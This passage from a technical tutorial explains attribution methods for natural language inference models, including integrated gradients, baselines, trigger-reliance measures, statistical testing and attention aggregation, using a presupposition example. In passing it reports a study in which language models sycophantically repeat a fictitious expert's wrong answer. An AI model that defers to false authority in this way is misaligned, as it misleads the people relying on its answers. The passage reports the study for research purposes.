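Here t is 1 if the premise contains the trigger, and o is 1 if the premise and hypothesis share a noun. Either cue alone brings F to its maximum of 1. "Theo will phone his lawyer" has both, so t + o = 2 and F = 1. A small change to t or o leaves t + o above 1, so F doesn't change and the gradient is 0 for both cues. Gradient times input is also 0, since 1 × 0 = 0.

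Adding noise doesn't help. SmoothGrad, which *GrAInS* (2025) describes alongside the other gradient methods, averages the gradient over many randomly perturbed copies of the input. If the noise on each cue has a standard deviation of 0.1, t + o would have to fall by about seven of its own standard deviations before the gradient became nonzero.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients (IG) measures the gradient at many points between a baseline input and the real one. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Let x′ be the baseline, with one embedding x′ᵢ for each token, and let α run from 0 to 1. The point x′ + α(x − x′) then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input. The score of token i is:

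IGᵢ = Σₖ (xᵢₖ − x′ᵢₖ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂xᵢₖ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

The integral is the average rate of change along the path, and the factor in front is how much the number changes from start to end. Gradient times input has the same form when the baseline is zero, but it uses only the rate at the end of the path.

IG scores have a property called completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

This follows from the chain rule. As α increases, F changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all tokens and all k, of (xᵢₖ − x′ᵢₖ) × ∂F/∂xᵢₖ. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in F, which is F(x) − F(x′), and integrating its terms separately gives the IG scores.

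In the two-cue example, the baseline is t = o = 0. On the path, t and o both equal α, so t + o = 2α. The gradient for each cue is 1 while α is below 0.5 and 0 once α is above 0.5, so it averages 0.5 over the path. Each cue changes by 1, so each gets a score of 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, which is F(1, 1) − F(0, 0).

Deleting the trigger gives min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so F stays the same, and deleting only the overlap has no effect either. The score of 0.5 is the trigger's share of the difference in F between having both cues and having neither, not the amount F would fall without the trigger. The gradient of 0 means only that small changes have no effect at this input, and the deletion result means only that neither cue is necessary while the other is present. Neither result shows that the model ignores the trigger.

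Nor does a score of 0.5 reveal how the cues combine. Two other rules give the same IG scores:

| Rule | Gradient for each cue | IG for each cue | Fall in F if one cue is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, t + o): either cue is enough | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (t + o)/2: each cue adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| t × o: both cues are necessary | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Two models can thus have identical IG scores on "his lawyer" even if only one of them needs the trigger. Testing them on the premises "a lawyer" and "his attorney" tells them apart, because each premise contains only one of the cues. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that IG does not address interactions between inputs or the logic a network uses.

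Completeness doesn't determine how to divide the credit either. For F = min(a, b), with a = 1, b = 3 and a baseline of zero, IG assigns 1 to a and 0 to b. The Shapley–Shubik method from economics, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be added, assigns 0.5 to each. Both pairs add up to 1, as completeness requires, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between them "somewhat subjective".

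### Which output to explain

An NLI researcher usually chooses between the entailment score, the entailment probability, the loss and the entailment margin.

The entailment score is the simplest choice, but a token that raises all three scores equally can get a high attribution for it without affecting the label. The margin, which is the entailment score minus the neutral score, removes such shared effects. The table uses invented numbers to show how the ranking can change:

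| Token | Contribution to entailment score | Contribution to neutral score | Contribution to margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theo | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| his | 0.6 | −0.5 | 1.1 |
| lawyer | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

"Theo" contributes most to the entailment score, but "his" contributes most to the difference between the entailment score and the neutral score. This way of comparing two outputs comes from *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022), which used gradients to explain why a model predicts one word rather than another. For instance, after "Can you stop the dog from", the word "dog" helps explain why GPT-2 prefers "barking" to "crying".

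The margin is usually the best choice for presupposition, where the question is typically why the model answered entailment and not neutral. It is also easy to interpret, because it equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the entailment probability to the neutral probability. A margin of 2 means that entailment is about 7.4 times as probable as neutral. Since IG is linear, a token's IG score for the margin is its score for entailment minus its score for neutral, if the baseline and path are the same.

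The margin leaves out contradiction, so when contradiction is the model's second choice, a researcher can subtract its score instead. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025), a study of image classifiers, includes this method of subtracting the strongest rival class's score.

They also restate a result from the original paper that explains what the probability measures. With s for a score, p for a probability and the letters E, N and C for the labels, the gradient of the entailment probability is:

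∂p_E/∂xᵢₖ = p_E(1 − p_E) × [∂s_E/∂xᵢₖ − w_N × ∂s_N/∂xᵢₖ − w_C × ∂s_C/∂xᵢₖ]

The weights w_N and w_C are the neutral and contradiction probabilities divided by their sum. If the three scores are 3, 1 and −1, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Explaining the probability is then much like explaining the margin, except that the contradiction score also contributes slightly.

The drawback is the factor p_E(1 − p_E), which is 0.115 in this example but about 0.001 when the probability of entailment is 0.999. At a single point, it shrinks every token's gradient by the same proportion, so it doesn't change the ranking of tokens. But IG combines gradients from many points, and the factor gives the most weight to those where p_E is close to 0.5, so IG scores for the probability and the margin can rank tokens differently.

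The loss is the quantity that training reduces, normally the negative logarithm of the gold label's probability. If the gold label is entailment, the gradient of the loss is the bracket above multiplied by −(1 − p_E). This reverses the sign, so a token with a positive score counts against entailment. Sign conventions vary, and the loss formula in Zaman and Belinkov (2022), *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, has no minus sign. *AllenNLP Interpret* (2019), a software toolkit, also uses the loss but takes the L2 norm afterwards, which removes the sign.

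The loss is a poor choice for items with a disputed gold label. For "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife", changing the gold label from entailment to neutral changes the attribution even though the model and its answer stay the same.

### Choosing a baseline

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline by asking what one wants to measure differences against. Text has no obvious equivalent of a black image, and each common choice of baseline has a weakness.

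A zero vector is easy to use as a baseline with any model. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding represents a word of no importance. They concede that a zero baseline doesn't correspond to any valid text. Padding tokens, which fill out short inputs, have their own embeddings, but models normally ignore them. If the attention mask marks padding in the baseline as real input, the model has to process embeddings it ignored during training.

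A mask token suits encoders such as BERT better because their pretraining inputs contained it. The fit is still imperfect, because pretraining masks only some of the tokens at a time, while this baseline masks all of them. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) also note in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* that the mask token isn't used in ordinary fine-tuning. Their tests, and others covered later, show that the choice of baseline can matter a great deal for BERT.

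Researchers must also decide which tokens the baseline leaves unchanged. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) compared zero, mask, padding and average embeddings as baselines on a RoBERTa model, and kept the start marker, separators and existing padding in every baseline. For those tokens, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, so their scores are always zero and can't show that the model ignores separators.

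The same method can be useful for NLI. If the baseline masks the premise but keeps the hypothesis, F(x′) is the model's output for the hypothesis with a blank premise. The IG scores then divide the change in output from adding the premise among the premise's tokens, which separates the premise's contribution from the effect of cues in the hypothesis alone. The drawback is that a noun appearing in both the premise and the hypothesis can get a score only in the premise.

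A real sentence can also serve as the baseline. Suppose the input is "Theo will phone his lawyer", the baseline is "Theo will phone a lawyer", and "his" and "a" are one token each. Only one embedding differs, so by completeness "his" gets the entire difference in F between the two sentences. This difference is what we want to measure, but we can get it without gradients by running the model on both sentences and subtracting.

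Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that F is near zero at the baseline, so that the scores add up to roughly the output for the real input. But NLI models often prefer one label even for blank input. If the margin F is 2 for the real pair and −1.5 for the baseline, the scores add up to 3.5, and 1.5 of that total reflects the model's preference for neutral on blank input. Reporting both values of F lets readers see this.

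### Steps and the completeness check

A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at m points along the path. In the two-cue example with m = 5, the points are α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the other three, so each cue gets 0.4 instead of the exact 0.5. With m = 25, 12 points fall below α = 0.5, so each cue gets 0.48.

Completeness makes it possible to detect this error without knowing the true scores. Aghababaei and colleagues use the formula:

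error = |Σᵢ IGᵢ − (F(x) − F(x′))| / |F(x) − F(x′)|

The error is 20% with five steps and 4% with 25. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the error within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They recommend checking the sum and adding steps if the error is too large. The percentage becomes misleading when F(x) and F(x′) are nearly equal. If the margins are 2.1 and 2.0, an error of 0.05 is 50% of the difference, so the absolute error is worth reporting too.

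A small error between the sum of the attributions and F(x) − F(x′) shows that the calculation is accurate, but it doesn't show that the attributions are faithful to the model. Assigning all of F(x) − F(x′) to the final full stop would also give the correct sum.

Some variants change the path, because the points between two embeddings do not correspond to real words. Discretized IG follows a bent path through points close to word embeddings. It keeps completeness but takes much longer to compute. Sequential IG moves one word at a time from a mask token to its real embedding while the other words stay fixed. Its scores no longer satisfy completeness across the sentence, as Aghababaei and colleagues note. By the chain-rule argument above, each word's score, summed over its embedding, must equal the change in F when that word alone is masked. Running the model twice, with and without the mask,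 would give the same number, which is 0 for both cues in the two-cue example.

### From embedding coordinates to word scores

IG produces d contributions for each token, one for each number in its embedding. Adding them, as in the formula above, preserves completeness. Taking their mean divides every score by d, which leaves the ranking and the ratios between tokens unchanged. The L2 norm can change the ranking because it ignores signs, so positive and negative contributions don't cancel. Suppose "his" has the contributions 0.9, −0.8 and 0.1, and "phone" has 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The sums are 0.2 and 0.6, so "phone" ranks higher, because the two large contributions for "his" nearly cancel. The norms are 1.21 and 0.37, so "his" ranks higher.

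For IG, the sum is the natural choice because it corresponds to a change in F. With the plain gradient, adding or averaging the rates measures the effect of raising every number in the embedding by the same amount. That direction has no particular meaning, so the norm makes more sense. In a comparison by Bastings and colleagues, the norm also did much better than the mean at finding planted shortcuts in BERT.

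Next, the researcher has to combine the scores of the pieces of any word that the tokenizer has split. Suppose "lawyer" is one token with a score of 0.4, and "attorney" is two tokens with scores of 0.3 and 0.2. Adding gives "attorney" a score of 0.5, higher than "lawyer", while averaging gives 0.25, which is lower. Adding preserves completeness but can favour words with many pieces. Averaging avoids this but understates how much the whole word contributed. The researcher can avoid the problem by choosing test words that are single tokens.

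The sign of a score matters for the margin because a negative score means that the token is evidence for neutral. If "his" scores −0.5, taking the absolute value would make it look like evidence for entailment, and setting negative scores to zero would hide its effect. However, when signed scores are averaged, positive and negative values can cancel. This can distort the trigger ratio, which compares the trigger with the average token.

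### Decoders and prompts

A decoder with a classification layer has three label scores, so the calculation is the same as for an encoder. For a prompted decoder that answers E, N or C, the entailment margin is the score of "E" minus the score of "N" at the position where the answer begins. Many tokenizers have separate tokens for "E" with and without a preceding space, and the researcher should use the one the model produces. If the letters change meaning from item to item, the margin has to be the score of whichever letter means entailment in that item minus the score of the letter that means neutral.

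Yin and Neubig found that gradient times input for a single predicted word often gives the highest score to the token just before it. The prompt in the study by Azin and colleagues ends with "Output:", which helps the model predict some answer letter but doesn't favour E over N. Subtracting the score of "N" from the score of "E" should remove much of this shared effect.

The instructions also get scores, and a phrase such as "must always be true" may influence the margin as much as the premise does. The method then assigns part of F(x) − F(x′) to words that are the same for every item. Keeping the instructions in the baseline and replacing only the two sentences avoids this. F(x′) then also shows whether the model prefers one letter when it has no sentences to compare.

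Choosing a baseline to replace the sentences is harder for models trained to predict the next token than for BERT. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a mask baseline for a model trained to fill in masked tokens, which has learned to treat the mask as missing information. It notes that next-token models have no such baseline and never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information.

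Real text can also serve as the baseline. *XU-RS* (2026) uses Expected Gradients, a variant of IG, to compare each medical exam question with other questions from the training data. The researchers shorten or pad each reference prompt to the length of the original so that every embedding has a counterpart. An NLI version could use other sentence pairs in the same prompt. The scores would then measure how an item differs from typical items, which is easier to interpret than its difference from zeros.

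Several recent methods are designed for decoders. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) introduce Grad-ELLM, which uses the attention layers. In each layer, the position that predicts the answer receives a weighted mixture of vectors from itself and earlier positions. Grad-ELLM first computes how the answer's score changes with each number in that mixture. It then multiplies these rates by each position's vector and by a weight based on how well that position matches the answer position's query. Finally, it adds up the products for each position, sets negative totals to zero, and combines the results across layers.

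This removes evidence against the chosen answer, so a researcher would need separate scores for entailment and neutral to find what favours neutral. By the later layers, each position also contains information from earlier tokens. A high score at "lawyer" in the hypothesis could therefore reflect "his" in the premise.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) starts from the vector that the model uses to score the answer token and passes it backwards through a simplified, linear copy of the network. Multiplying the result by each input embedding gives the token scores. The method needs only one forward and one backward pass, but its treatment of attention breaks completeness, so the sum of the scores can't be used to check for errors. Since the backward pass is linear, starting it from the vector for "E" minus the vector for "N" should explain the margin between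 the two labels.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik and Bastian, 2026) combines three measures: how tokens influence one another across layers, how the gradient itself changes, and how much information is lost when a token is masked. The change in the gradient can show that cues interact. For t × o, the gradient for t rises as o rises. But when either cue is enough on its own, as in min(1, t + o), and both are present, the gradient stays at 0 under small changes and masking one cue has no effect. The second and third measures would then both be zero.

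When the model writes out its reasoning before answering, the gradient of the answer captures the direct influence of the prompt and of the generated text, but not how the prompt influenced that text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) solves this by attributing every generated token to all the tokens before it. The method sets negative scores to zero, rescales each token's incoming scores to add up to 1, and multiplies the scores along the paths from the prompt to the answer.

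Suppose the model generates one reasoning token, "possesses", which gets 0.8 of its influence from "his" and 0.2 from "lawyer". The answer gets 0.6 of its influence from "possesses", 0.1 directly from "his" and 0.3 directly from "lawyer". In total, "his" has 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 and "lawyer" has 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42. The direct scores alone would rank "lawyer" first. If the answer is a single token with no reasoning before it, the method gives the same result as an ordinary attribution, except that scores are rescaled and negative ones are removed.

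All these methods require access to the model's weights. Companies that offer models only through an interface typically return text and sometimes the probabilities of likely tokens, but not gradients. If the probabilities of E and N are available, a researcher can still remove or replace one word at a time and record how the margin changes. Running IG on an open model instead would explain only the open model, even if both models gave the same labels.

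### Settings to report

Small omissions can make a saliency result impossible to reproduce. When Eriksson and colleagues repeated the image study, the original researchers told them that one limit in the experiments had been 0.003, not the published 0.001. They also had to correct an equation. In the study of conditionals, Azin and colleagues give the general formula for IG but not the baseline, the number of steps, the exact output or how they reduced embeddings to token scores. *XU-RS* is more explicit about its decoder. It keeps the original attention mask and token positions when it changes the embeddings, holds the model's weights fixed and turns off dropout, a source of randomness used in training.

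For a saliency study of the lawyer sentences, a complete description would cover the following:

| Setting | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, fine-tuning data and number of training runs | RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on MultiNLI, three runs |
| Input | Full text or prompt, special tokens and tokenizer | Start marker, premise, separators, hypothesis, end marker |
| Output | Score, probability, loss or margin, and for which label or answer token | Entailment score minus neutral score |
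| Method | Attribution method, software and version | IG with a straight path |
| Embeddings | Whether they include position information | Word embeddings only, positions unchanged |
| Baseline | Replacement embedding, tokens left unchanged and attention mask | Mask tokens for all words, special tokens and attention mask unchanged |
| Steps | Number, spacing and completeness error | 300 equal steps, largest error 2% |
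| Reduction | How each embedding becomes one number | Sum |
| Words | How the scores of word pieces are combined | Sum |
| Signs | Whether negative scores are kept, and any rescaling | Signs kept, no rescaling |
| Randomness | Dropout, numerical precision and random seeds | Dropout off, 32-bit precision |
| Raw values | F for the input and for the baseline | Margins of 2.0 and −1.5 |

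## Turning token scores into a measure of reliance on the trigger

To compare hundreds of sentences, a researcher has to reduce each sentence's token scores to one or two numbers about the trigger. The choice of tokens and formula can determine the result. The invented scores below are IG scores for the entailment margin, with the premise "Theo will phone his lawyer" and the hypothesis "Theo has a lawyer". They add up to 2.0.

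| Premise token | Score | Hypothesis token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theo | 0.20 | Theo | 0.05 |
| will | 0.05 | has | 0.30 |
| phone | −0.30 | a | −0.10 |
| his | 0.10 | lawyer | 0.80 |
| lawyer | 0.90 | | |

### Marking the trigger

The nine tokens average 0.22. "His" scores 0.10, less than half that average, while the two words "his lawyer" average 0.50, more than double it. The model would therefore appear to make little use of the trigger if a researcher marked only the possessive, but to rely on it if they marked the whole phrase.

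Scoring only the trigger word and scoring the whole phrase are both defensible. "His" doesn't introduce "Theo has a lawyer" by itself, because the noun specifies what Theo has. But a high score for "lawyer" may reflect only word overlap. Azin and colleagues list possessive pronouns as triggers, but elsewhere treat the whole phrase "his beading tools" as the trigger. "Again" raises a similar problem, since the rest of the clause specifies what happened before.

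The safest solution is to mark "his" and "lawyer" separately before computing any scores, then report a score for each. Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, using prompts in which a fictitious expert endorses a wrong answer. They marked the expert's credentials and claim as separate parts of the authority text, then calculated the claim's share of that text's positive attribution. By the same calculation, "his" has only 10% of the positive attribution of "his lawyer".

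How scores are combined within a span also matters. *Learning to Explain* (2026) gives a word the highest score among its pieces. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) compared sums, maximums and a single attribution for the span's averaged embedding, and found mostly similar trends. However, that study scored whole examples within a prompt, and differences are less likely to even out in a two-word span. For "his lawyer", the sum is 1.00, the mean is 0.50 and the maximum is 0.90, which is the score for "lawyer" alone.

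Edited sentences also need a rule for which token to mark. "Theo will phone a lawyer" has no possessive, so the natural comparison is with "a", which fills the same position.

### The trigger ratio

The trigger ratio compares the trigger with the average token:

trigger ratio = average score of the trigger tokens / average score of all tokens

If no score is negative, the ratio is easy to interpret. A ratio of 1 means that the trigger is average, and the maximum is the number of tokens divided by the number of trigger tokens. Signed scores remove these limits. The following calculation is an illustration, not data from a study. It uses a 20-token input whose trigger tokens average 0.6:

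| Total of all scores | Average of all tokens | Trigger ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 12 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| −0.4 | −0.02 | −30 |

The trigger contributes the same amount towards entailment in every row. The ratio is negative in the last row only because other tokens outweigh the trigger. If the total in that row rose from −0.4 to 0.4, the ratio would jump from −30 to 30. Averaging over sentences doesn't solve this, since the average of the three ratios is still negative (−5.75).

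The total equals F(x) − F(x′) by completeness, so it depends on the baseline. If the margin for the real pair is 2.0, a baseline margin of 1.0 gives a total of 1.0, and a baseline margin of 2.4 gives −0.4. Changing the baseline would usually change the trigger's score too, but not necessarily in proportion. Two models that favour different labels on blank input can therefore have very different ratios even if their trigger scores are equal. So the ratios in the study by Azin and colleagues (11–17 for RoBERTa and below 1 for DeBERTa) don't by themselves show that RoBERTa relied more on the trigger.

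The number of tokens also affects the ratio. Adding five tokens with scores of zero to the 20-token input raises the ratio from 12 to 15. Counting special tokens that the baseline leaves unchanged would have this effect, and an extra clause in an edited sentence could too.

### Alternatives to the ratio

Several other measures avoid dividing by a total that can be close to zero. For the lawyer pair, they give the following results:

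| Measure | "his" | "his lawyer" |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger ratio | 0.45 | 2.25 |
| Share of absolute attribution | 4% | 36% |
| Share of positive attribution | 4% | 42% |
| Average z-score | −0.33 | 0.75 |
| Share of the span's tokens among the top K | 0% | 50% |

If every token had the same score, "his" would have a share of 11% and "his lawyer" 22%. All five measures put "his" below average or outside the top tokens but make "his lawyer" look important. Researchers therefore still need to choose the right span, even with a better formula.

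The share of absolute attribution is the sum of the absolute scores for the trigger divided by the sum of the absolute scores for all tokens, so it is always between 0 and 1. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) introduced this kind of measure for images, as the proportion of non-negative attribution that falls inside a marked object. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) converts signed IG scores for text into absolute ones. The completeness check has to come before this conversion, because absolute scores no longer add up to F(x) − F(x′).

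*To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align* (2020) used absolute scores for NLI to count both tokens that pushed the model towards the gold label and tokens that pushed it away. A study of trigger use needs to distinguish these effects, so it should also report the sign of each score.

Nguyen and colleagues kept only positive scores and calculated the authority text's share of the total for the authority text and the question. They left out the surrounding prompt text, partly because opening tokens can get unusually high scores. In 29 of 30 combinations of model and prompt format, the authority text's share was higher when the model repeated the expert's wrong answer than when it answered correctly. Word overlap may explain part of this difference, because the expert's claim contained the answer letter whose score the researchers explained only when the model agreed with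 the expert.

A token's z-score is its score minus the average score of all tokens, divided by the standard deviation of those scores. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package for testing attribution on time series, includes the average z-score at marked positions, a measure adapted from eye-tracking research. If the standard deviation in the 20-token example is 0.5, the three cases with ratios of 12, 0.75 and −30 have z-scores of 1.10, −0.40 and 1.24, so the first and third cases now score similarly, as they should.

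Ranks also don't depend on the total. "His" ranks fifth of the nine tokens. Arras and colleagues' rank measure takes the K highest scores, where K is the size of the marked region, and gives the share that fall inside it. For "his lawyer", K is 2 and the top two tokens are the two occurrences of "lawyer", so the result is 50%. However, ranks omit the size of the gaps between scores, so a trigger ranked first may lead by 0.01 or by 1.

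Another option is to compare the trigger with a matched control word in the same sentence. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) does this for grammatical agreement. If a model correctly predicts a plural verb, the highest-scoring plural noun before the verb should score above the highest-scoring singular noun. If the model wrongly predicts a singular verb, the order should reverse. With a transformer on natural sentences, integrated gradients passed this test 73.4% of the time and the plain gradient 55.1%. A single item with the wrong order is therefore weak evidence about the model, as the error may come from the attribution method.

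An NLI version could use the premise "Theo will phone his lawyer about her invoice". For the hypothesis "Theo has a lawyer", "his" is the trigger and "her" is the control. For "The lawyer has an invoice", the roles are reversed. If "his" scores higher with the first hypothesis and "her" with the second, the position or frequency of the two pronouns can't explain the reversal, because the premise is the same. The size of the difference depends on the scale of the model's margins, so the percentage of items on which the trigger scores higher than its control is easier to compare between models.

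A model can do well without the premise, as *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) also notes, so the hypothesis tokens should have a separate total. In the lawyer example, they contribute 1.05 of the 2.0. This doesn't show that the model ignored the premise, since "lawyer" in the hypothesis may have scored 0.80 because it matched "lawyer" in the premise.

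Single-token scores can't show such a match. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives a fact-checking example in which the name "Rodney" matters because it occurs in both the claim and the evidence, and it describes methods that score pairs of tokens or spans. For the lawyer sentences, a high score for the two occurrences of "lawyer" would suggest that the model relied on word overlap, while a high score for "his" with "has" would be better evidence that it used possession.

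### Comparing original and edited sentences

Suppose a researcher adds an unrelated clause to each premise and measures how much the trigger's score falls. Each original and its edited version form a pair, and the test should use the differences within pairs. This removes variation between sentences, for example because some nouns score higher than others. With N pairs, an average difference m and a standard deviation s of the differences, the paired t-test uses:

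t = m / (s / √N)

The pairs have to be independent. Twenty pairs made by editing the same sentence are not, so the researcher should average their scores first or use a mixed model, which accounts for variation between the original sentences.

Studies often run many such tests. For example, four models, three types of trigger and three edits require 36 tests. If no real differences exist, 1.8 of these will have p-values below 0.05 on average. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one such false positive is 84%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0014 here. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of false positives among the significant results. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with 0.05 × i / (number of tests). The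 largest p-value that meets its threshold is significant, and so are all smaller ones.

For example, five tests might give p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60. The thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three results are significant, whereas only the first would be under Bonferroni.

An effect size should accompany a p-value, which doesn't measure how large a difference is. Cohen's d divides the difference by a standard deviation. Nguyen and colleagues compared separate groups of responses and report values of up to 1.74, which is very large, for the difference between agreeing and correct responses. For paired data, researchers often divide by the standard deviation of the differences instead, which gives a d that is not directly comparable. The average difference in the original units, with a confidence interval, is also useful.

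A non-significant result doesn't show that two sets of scores are the same. The following invented results all have a standard deviation of 0.30:

| Pairs | Average fall in trigger score | p-value | 95% confidence interval | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.11 | −0.02 to 0.22 | 0.00 to 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.04 to 0.16 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 0.18 | −0.01 to 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.04 |

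The average fall is the same with 25 pairs as with 100, but it is significant only with 100. With 25 pairs, the data are compatible with both no change and a fall of 0.22. Correcting for multiple tests makes this problem worse, because stricter thresholds make more results non-significant.

An equivalence test can provide evidence that any difference is too small to matter. The researcher chooses the largest difference that would be negligible, say 0.10. Two one-sided t-tests then check whether the true difference is above −0.10 and below 0.10. To show equivalence, both must be significant at 0.05, which happens exactly when the entire 90% confidence interval lies between −0.10 and 0.10. Only the study with 400 pairs passes. The study with 25 pairs shows neither a difference nor equivalence.

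Researchers have to justify the limit and set it before looking at the results. One option is to take a model known to use possessives, measure how much the score falls when "his" changes to "a", and set the limit at a small fraction of that fall.

### How people misread heatmaps

Researchers often present token scores as a heatmap, with darker colours for higher scores. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022), 50 crowdworkers each viewed 150 coloured sentences from reviews and rated how important one word in each had been to the model. The colours were assigned at random, so any consistent influence on the 7,500 ratings other than colour had to come from the readers or the display.

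Colour had the strongest effect on ratings, but they also rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. The researchers suggest the rise occurred because longer words have a larger coloured area. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings, and words with strong positive or negative sentiment got higher ones. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because it was unclear why a full stop would be important. Readers may therefore adjust a faithful attribution to fit what they find plausible.

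The word-length effect also appeared in a German study with 25 participants and in an English study that used real IG scores. In the lawyer sentences, readers may therefore underestimate the importance of "his" relative to "lawyer" or "attorney", even when the words are shaded equally dark.

Neighbouring words can also distort ratings. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) had 100 participants rate words in Wikipedia sentences. With random scores, a word of medium importance seemed more important if the word to its left was darker and the two formed a common phrase, such as "New York". Outside such phrases, a darker neighbour made the word seem less important. With scores computed from an NLI model, the effect within phrases came from the word on the right and wasn't always in the same direction. "His lawyer" may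 be too loose to count as a common phrase, so it is hard to predict how "lawyer" would affect how important "his" seems to readers.

Schuff and colleagues also tested bar charts, which give every word the same amount of space. The charts removed the word-length effect but not the effect of a word's rank within its sentence. Adjusting the colours to compensate for expected errors stopped ratings from drifting during the experiment, but introduced a different word-length bias. Both studies used laypeople, and specialists may make different mistakes. A bar chart with the scores printed beside it would at least let readers check their impression of "his" against the number.

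## Reading attention between the trigger and its context

Researchers use attention to look for links between a trigger and the words around it because each attention weight relates two positions, whereas a saliency score rates a single token.

### How an attention head mixes information

Each transformer layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. The smaller BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total. From each token's current numbers, a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The attention weight that position i gives to position j depends on how well the query at i matches the key at j:

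αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. This is the softmax function again, so the weights from one position always add up to 1. The head's output at position i is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Suppose a head is updating "lawyer" in an input of three tokens, and the scaled matches are 2, 1 and 0:

| Token | Match | exp(match) | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
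|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| separator | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (0.1, 0) | (0.07, 0) |
| his | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.49) |
| lawyer | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (1, 0) | (0.09, 0) |

The output is (0.16, 0.49). "Lawyer" attends mostly to the separator, but most of the output comes from "his" because the separator's value vector is tiny.

### From single weights to a phrase-to-phrase score

The lawyer pair has nine words and three special tokens in BERT. Each head therefore produces 12 × 12 = 144 weights, and the whole model produces 20,736. A researcher has to combine many of these weights to get one number for the link between two phrases.

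Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, used a simple rule for words that the tokenizer splits. They added up the weights going to the pieces of a word and averaged the weights coming from them, so that each word still gave out a total of 1. The same rule works for phrases. The table shows invented weights from "Star Wars" to "attends a movie festival" in one head:

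| From | attends | a | movie | festival | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Wars | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The score for this head is the average of the two sums, 0.10. The researcher then averages the scores over all heads and layers and normalises the result by dividing it by some typical amount of attention.

The choice of divisor can reverse the conclusion. In an encoder with 25 input tokens, the average weight is always 1/25 = 0.04, because the weights from each position add up to 1. If the score is 0.10 after averaging over heads, dividing it by 0.04 gives 2.5, which suggests a strong link. But the target phrase has four tokens, which would get 0.16 between them if attention were spread evenly, so 0.10 is weak by comparison.

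An edit that changes the length of the target phrase can also change its summed attention score. Replacing "attends a movie festival" with "attends the conference" shortens the target from four tokens to three. Even if the model spread its attention evenly over all tokens, the summed score divided by the average weight would fall from 4 to 3. Averaging over the target tokens instead of summing them avoids this.

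Averaging attention over heads hides specialised ones. Clark and colleagues found a BERT head in which possessives attended to the noun they modify 80.5% of the time, compared with 47.7% for a rule that always picks the next word. Another head linked pronouns to an earlier mention of the same person or thing 64% of the time, compared with 29% for a rule that picks the nearest mention. Interpreting "his lawyer" requires linking "his" both to "lawyer" and to the person it refers to.

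Averaging attention across heads can hide the fact that one head has stopped tracking the possessive. Suppose one head gives a weight of 0.80 from "his" to "lawyer" and the other 143 give 0.01 each, for an average of 0.0155. If the first head's weight fell to 0.10 and the others rose by only 0.005 each, the average would be 0.0156.

### Two measures for conditionals

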